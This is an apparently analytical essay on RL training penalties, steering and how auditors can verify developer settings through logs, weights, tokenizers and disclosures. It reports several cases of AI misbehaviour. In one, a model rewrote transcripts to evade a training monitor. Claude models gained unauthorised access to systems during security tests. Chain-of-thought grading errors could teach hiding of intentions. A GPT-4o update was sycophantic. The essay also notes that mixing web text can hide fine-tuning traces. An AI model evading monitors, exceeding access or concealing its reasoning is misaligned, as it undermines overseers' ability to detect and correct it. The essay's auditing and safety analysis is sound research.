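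The researchers explain this by the path that training takes. After the reward stops rising in each stage, the gradients shrink and the model settles in a flatter region, where small changes to its weights affect the reward less. The reward model was more accurate there, so the next stage began with more reliable rewards. The formula for the optimum leaves out this path, which limits how well it can predict the effect of a given β.

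Resets did not have this advantage on every task. On general instructions, they did worse than a fixed penalty for the 3B model (49% against 53%) and about as well for the two smaller models. Resets also take many more training steps. Gradient regularisation did best at all three sizes, with 59% for the 3B model, so the gain from resets may come from smaller gradients rather than from the new reference. The theory behind this covers only sharp peaks in the reward, and a model could still settle on a wrong answer that lies in a flat region.

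### Mixing in other text

Some alternatives to a larger β change what the model trains on. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. Reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests, including two of reading comprehension. Mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text largely reversed this, with little loss of reward. Raising β to as much as 100 times its usual value reduced the reward and did not fully restore the scores.

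The KL penalty measures change only in the model's answers to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. If those prompts rarely involve reading comprehension, the penalty does little to protect it. Pretraining text covers far more situations, so training on it can preserve abilities that the prompts never test.

InstructGPT is weaker evidence for frequency than it first appears, because the researchers varied the coefficient on the pretraining loss, not the amount of pretraining text. The experiment therefore compares two magnitudes, the weight on the KL penalty and the weight on the pretraining loss. It supports training on the right examples, but it is not evidence that showing them more often works better than giving them more weight.

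### Sampling bad answers more often

Zhao and colleagues' method changes frequency more directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so training directly corrects a bad answer only when the model produces it. This happens less often as training succeeds. If a bad answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that it won't appear in 1,000 samples.

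The researchers therefore train a second model to produce bad answers that the first model is still fairly likely to give. They add a separately weighted term to the loss that makes those answers less likely. In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens, which let the researchers calculate the total probability of an offensive completion. With ordinary training, this probability fell quickly at first and then hardly changed. The new method kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

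They also tested models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on longer answers. They compared the new method with, among other methods, ordinary training using a reward that punished bad answers more heavily, which changes magnitude instead of frequency. At the same average reward, the new method generally produced fewer very bad answers, although with the smaller model this was true only where such answers were already rare. It used the same number of samples as the other methods but made half as many updates to the main model.

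All the methods in these larger tests included a KL penalty, so sampling bad answers more often supplemented the penalty rather than replacing it. With weaker penalties, the models took longer to converge, and the new method fell far behind ordinary training that had twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues expect the new method to regain its advantage with longer training, but they didn't have the computing power to check.

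### Updating only some tokens

The KL penalty covers every token, but a developer can choose which tokens the model learns from. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and computed the updates only from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, where the model was least certain what to write next. The choice of token at these points often determines which way an argument goes.

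On the 8B model, this worked about as well as learning from every token. On the 32B model, it raised scores on two years of a competition exam by about 8 and 11 percentage points. Learning only from the other 80% of tokens did much worse. The choice of tokens therefore mattered more than their number, as it did for steering.

Learning from a fifth of the tokens can also change the model's output on the rest, because all tokens share the same weights. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, whether a wrong answer became more or less common on one problem depended partly on how many other problems accepted it. This dependence disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model. A developer who selects tokens would still need to measure the KL divergence at every token to find out where the model had changed.

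Wang, Yu and colleagues measured success at mathematics, not reward hacking, and trained without a KL penalty. Their results therefore support selecting tokens as a way to learn more from the same answers, but don't show whether doing so would keep a model safer than raising β would.

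## Which setting an outsider can check

An outsider can check a frequency more easily than a magnitude if the developer has kept good logs. Without logs, both settings are hard to recover, and neither number is enough to predict the effect. The case for frequency is that it is a count, and it has four premises:

1. The share of units that receive the intervention is well defined.
2. The developer records it.
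3. An outsider can verify the record.
4. The share tells the outsider what the intervention did.

Which setting an outsider can check depends on their access. An inspector might get both the logs and the weights, a researcher who downloads an open model gets the weights, and a customer sees only the answers.

### Defining the count

The share of training that an error affects depends on the unit used to measure it. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed an error that had affected about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a training task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The code that calculated the rewards had access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Developers try to prevent this because a reward that depends on the reasoning could teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning. Some of the affected episodes involved operating a computer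 through its graphical interface, which can take many steps. If the affected episodes were five times as long as the others, they would contain about 30% of the tokens.

The 8% also includes every episode in which the reward code had access to the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning changed the reward. It doesn't measure how much the reasoning affected the reward.

Counting harmful episodes is harder, because someone has to decide which ones are harmful. If a monitor flags them, the measured frequency depends on how good the monitor is. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on known reward hacks, the monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough to rate them as a severe issue. It missed one because an inoculation prompt had described the behaviour as permissible. Mythos Preview then rewrote transcripts to avoid detection, with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning.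 This brought about 40% of the tested hacks below the threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

Complete logs don't guarantee a complete count either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic found them by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts. It later learned that the search had missed a set of relevant transcripts containing a fourth incident, and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

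### Logs, seeds and replays

The count is much clearer for a token gate. A log needs one bit per token, so a billion tokens take up 125 megabytes.

Suppose a developer steers tokens at random with p = 0.5 and gives an auditor a log of 10,000 tokens, 5,030 of them steered. The realised ratio is exactly 50.3%. As an estimate of p, it has a standard error of half a percentage point, which gives a 95% range of about 49.3% to 51.3%. The auditor can accept the stated setting and rule out 45% or 55%. But if the developer had flipped one coin for each block of 64 tokens, the same log would contain only 156 flips, and the standard error would be four percentage points.

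Instead of the log, the developer could keep the seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. Running the same program with the same seed repeats every draw. Without the log or the seed, nobody, including the developer, can reliably reconstruct which tokens a random gate steered. One seed for a whole server may not be enough, because the order in which requests arrive can change which token gets which draw. A separate seed for each response solves this. For gates that respond to the model's activations, such as Eshraghi and colleagues' closed-loop gate, the auditor also needs the weights, the steering vector and the text.

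A coefficient is simpler to record, since one entry can cover a whole deployment, but it means little without the vector, the layer, the steered positions and any limits or rescaling applied afterwards, so the record has to include those too. The file is still small, since a vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each.

An auditor with the logs and weights can check both settings with one test. The auditor picks responses at random, runs the model again with the recorded vector, coefficient, gates and sampling seed, and compares the new text with the old. A false coefficient or gate record can change the text, although an error too small to change any word would go undetected. Small numerical differences between machines can also cause mismatches, so the auditor should use the same hardware and software if possible.

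If 5% of the responses have false records that change the text, replaying 100 responses at random gives a 99.4% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance is about 10%.

Frequency has little advantage for this auditor. It has more for one who can read the logs but can't run the model, because an auditor can count open gates without knowing anything about the vector.

### Weights without logs

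Steering usually takes place in the software that runs the model, so an auditor who has only the weights may find no sign of it. Dense steering is a partial exception, because adding the same αv at every token is equivalent to adding a bias (a fixed list of numbers) to a layer's output. If a developer saves that bias in the weights, an auditor who also has the original weights can subtract them to recover αv, which gives the magnitude of the steering. A random gate can't be saved as a fixed bias, so the auditor can't recover the frequency of random steering this way.

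A model's weights combine the effects of every training example. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested how much an auditor can learn by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at a middle layer, and averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions.

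One method converts the differences into words the model associates with them, such as "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking. The other uses them as steering vectors, which makes the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data. GPT-5 then received the results and tried to work out what the model had learned in fine-tuning.

GPT-5 identified the broad objective for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models when it had the activation differences between each model and its original, plus five queries to the two models. Without the activation differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 queries. The differences also helped it identify specific details much more often. It scored at least four out of five for 30% of the models with them, compared with 1% without them. The method still worked when the original was the base model from before chat training, so an auditor doesn't necessarily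 need the version from just before fine-tuning.

The traces weakened quickly when the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. They kept 40,000 fine-tuning examples about false facts and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Adding just 4,000 samples, which left the fine-tuning examples at 91% of the mixture, made the traces much harder to read. When web text made up half of the mixture, GPT-5 no longer averaged above two points with any of the three models tested.

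Mixing reduced the traces partly because the models learned less. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces disappeared after the first 4,000 samples, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This trade-off was much weaker in the other two models, so mixing did more to hide what the models had learned than to stop them from learning it. Broad chat training left few or no detectable traces.

The method therefore works best when narrow data makes up nearly all of the fine-tuning set, and it identifies the subject of that data but not its share of the set or the number of examples. It could also miss a behaviour that depends on a trigger, since random web text is unlikely to contain the trigger. This matters for harmless-looking data that has an effect only when mixed with other data. Activations can still be more sensitive than answers, as with the feature in GPT-4o that became more active when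 5% of the data was bad.

The size of an internal change is also a poor guide to its importance. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared versions of four models fine-tuned on harmful and harmless advice, and ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how much their activity differed between versions. They then steered along about 30 promising features per model. Only 20% of these caused misalignment, and a feature's rank did not correlate with its effect.

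### Recovering a mixture from the tokenizer

The tokenizer can reveal more about pretraining data than the weights can. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and developers often publish it even for closed models so that customers can estimate their costs. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed how to use a tokenizer to estimate the proportions of languages, code and other kinds of text.

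Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes, finds the pair that occurs most often in its training text, and merges that pair into a new token. It then repeats the process, so the published list of merges shows which pair was most common at each step.

Suppose the training text contains only English and Python code, and let a be the share of English. In sample texts, the pair X occurs 10 times per thousand bytes in English and twice in Python, while Y occurs 4 times in English and 12 times in Python. If the tokenizer merged X before Y, then

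10a + 2(1 − a) ≥ 4a + 12(1 − a)

so a is at least 62.5%. If it merged Y before another pair that occurs 7 times in English and 3 times in Python, a is at most 75%. (This ignores changes in the counts after each merge.) A real tokenizer provides thousands of merges, each of which the auditor can compare with many other pairs. The auditor's sample texts aren't the actual training data, so some of the inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues allow violations and choose the mixture that makes their total as small as possible.

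For each main setting, they trained 100 tokenizers on known mixtures and tested the method on them. The table converts the average squared errors into typical errors per category.

| Test | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 human languages | 0.015 |
| 10 programming languages | 0.07 |
| 5 kinds of English text and code | 1.3 |
| 10 human languages, with samples from a different kind of source | 1.7 |
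| 10 human languages, random guessing | 12 |

No comparable method exists for recovering a steering coefficient from a published file. But the tokenizer's training data can differ from the model's. LLaMA's developers reported that 82% of its pretraining data came from two web collections and 4.5% from books, while Hayase and colleagues estimated that its tokenizer's training data was 11% web text and 23% books. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the developers trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. If so, their estimate is reasonable for the tokenizer's data but does not describe the model's pretraining data.

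Llama 3's tokenizer could also mislead an outsider, because its first 100,000 merges are copied from GPT-3.5's tokenizer and reflect OpenAI's choice of data. The researchers analysed only the 27,744 new merges, which came mostly from non-English text and code.

The auditor also has to choose the categories in advance and find sample text for each. The method can separate French from Python, but a small set of poisoned recipes would look like other English text. The method also can't detect fine-tuning data, because developers normally fix the tokenizer before training the model.

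### Answers alone

An auditor who sees only answers can measure how often the behaviour occurs but can't tell which settings produced that rate. In the theory's worked example, steering a quarter of the responses at full strength and steering all of them at 37% of full strength both gave a rate of 26%. With 10,000 answers, the auditor can measure this rate to within about a percentage point, but ordinary fine-tuning without steering could produce the same rate.

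Greater access to the controls would help an auditor more than extra answers. If the developer confirmed that it gated whole responses and let the auditor switch the steering fully on and off, the auditor could measure the two end points and calculate p from the straight line between them. The auditor could then estimate p to within about three percentage points from 1,000 ordinary answers.

The text of the answers might contain clues about the setting that a yes-or-no measure leaves out. Gating whole responses can leave some answers strongly affected and others unaffected, while weak steering affects them all slightly. But the same pattern could arise if constant steering worked only on certain prompts. Token gating is harder to detect because the steered tokens are scattered within each answer. The effect may also hardly vary with p, as with toxicity on Gemma above p = 0.5, in which case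 a small error in measuring the behaviour would cause a large error in estimating p.

### What developers publish

Most outsiders have to rely on what developers publish, either by choice or because the law requires it. LLaMA's developers published a mixture table with shares for seven sources, including 4.5% each for code, Wikipedia and books. Such a table gives an auditor figures to test, but it doesn't show how many harmful examples each source contains.

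Magnitude settings in training are easy to disclose in full. Vetter and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.0001, the optimiser, the batch size, one pass over 5,400 examples per subject, and a random seed of 0 for every experiment. Another researcher could repeat the fine-tuning with their published code and the same public datasets. But Vetter and colleagues couldn't examine the data from which the models had first learned their personas, because the developers hadn't released it, so they had to use a million documents from an open collection instead.

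The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content before placing a general-purpose model on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form, which it describes as a "common minimal baseline". The form covers the types of data and the overall size of the training set, and has space for links to earlier versions of the summary. To calculate the share of poisoned or synthetic examples, an auditor would need their number as well as the overall size. Predicting their effect would also require the batch size, the order of training and the learning rate.

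A published share of zero harmful training examples wouldn't prove that a model is aligned either. Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

### Whether stated shares predicted harm

In several cases, laboratories have published the share of training episodes that an error affected, mostly for errors that exposed the chain of thought. These figures are useful for testing whether an outsider who knows how often an error occurred can tell how much harm to expect.

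The error in Mythos Preview's training also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a separate, earlier error had exposed the reasoning (the "CoT") in under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6. For the later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Webull reports that Anthropic estimated the share was at least 2.7% of episodes and aims to keep it below 0.1% in future. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-5.4 Thinking, where a grader that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of episodes.

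Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the 8% error if the inspector knew what to look for. The table gives the chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one affected episode.

| Model | Affected share | Chance of at least one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | at least 2.7% | at least 94% |
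| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | under 0.01% | under 1% |

The share therefore indicates how easily an auditor could have found the error, but not how much harm it caused. Anthropic doesn't know whether the 8% error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it thinks the error plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Claude models leave some of their thinking out of the chain of thought, but that these errors aren't the main reason. The smallest error may also have mattered more than its share suggests, because the affected samples came near the end of training.

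Redwood also suggests an automatic test, in which an auditor changes the reasoning in a sample of episodes, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the reward changes. This would measure both the share of affected rewards and the size of the change.

The size of the reasoning's influence on the reward matters because a grader could have access to the reasoning in every episode without its scores changing. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which examines the GPT-5.4 incident, the expected harm depends on the total amount of training, the share of it affected, and how much the reasoning influenced the reward. OpenAI published the affected share but keeps the total amount of training secret for commercial reasons. It also found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's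 scores, and that a test of how well the chain of thought exposes misbehaviour gave stable results throughout the affected training.

Redwood guesses that the total might have been ten trillion tokens. If so, 1.5% would be 150 billion tokens. If the reasoning affected only 1% of those rewards, that would still be 1.5 billion tokens' worth of training.

The review also describes how a rare effect could escape OpenAI's checks. Suppose the model mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those episodes. They make up 0.0015% of all episodes (the review misplaces a decimal and gives 0.015%), yet the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals. Redwood thinks this is unlikely and largely agrees with OpenAI that the error probably did little damage. One reason is that all but one of OpenAI's follow-up experiments had a larger number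 of affected samples, as opposed to a larger share, than any of the released models, and the experiments didn't produce the changes in reasoning that OpenAI looked for.

In another case, a behaviour spread well beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit of OpenAI's models of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the training of a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward for that personality favoured answers containing these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as other answers.

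Those figures helped OpenAI find the source, but they understate how far the habit had spread. The company applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Later models could also learn the habit from earlier models' answers. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never released with the Nerdy personality, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. An auditor who knew exactly how often the Nerdy reward applied would have had no reason to expect this.

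The clearest case of a changed magnitude is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout.

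The post doesn't give the weight of either reward, so an outsider can't tell how large the change was. A record of the main reward's weight alone might not have shown any change. For example, if that weight stayed at 1 and the new reward had a weight of 0.25, the main reward's share of the total weight would fall from 100% to 80%.

Even knowing all the weights wouldn't have been enough to predict the result. OpenAI knew them, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its standard tests and a small user trial also gave good results, but none of the checks it used to decide whether to release the model tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.
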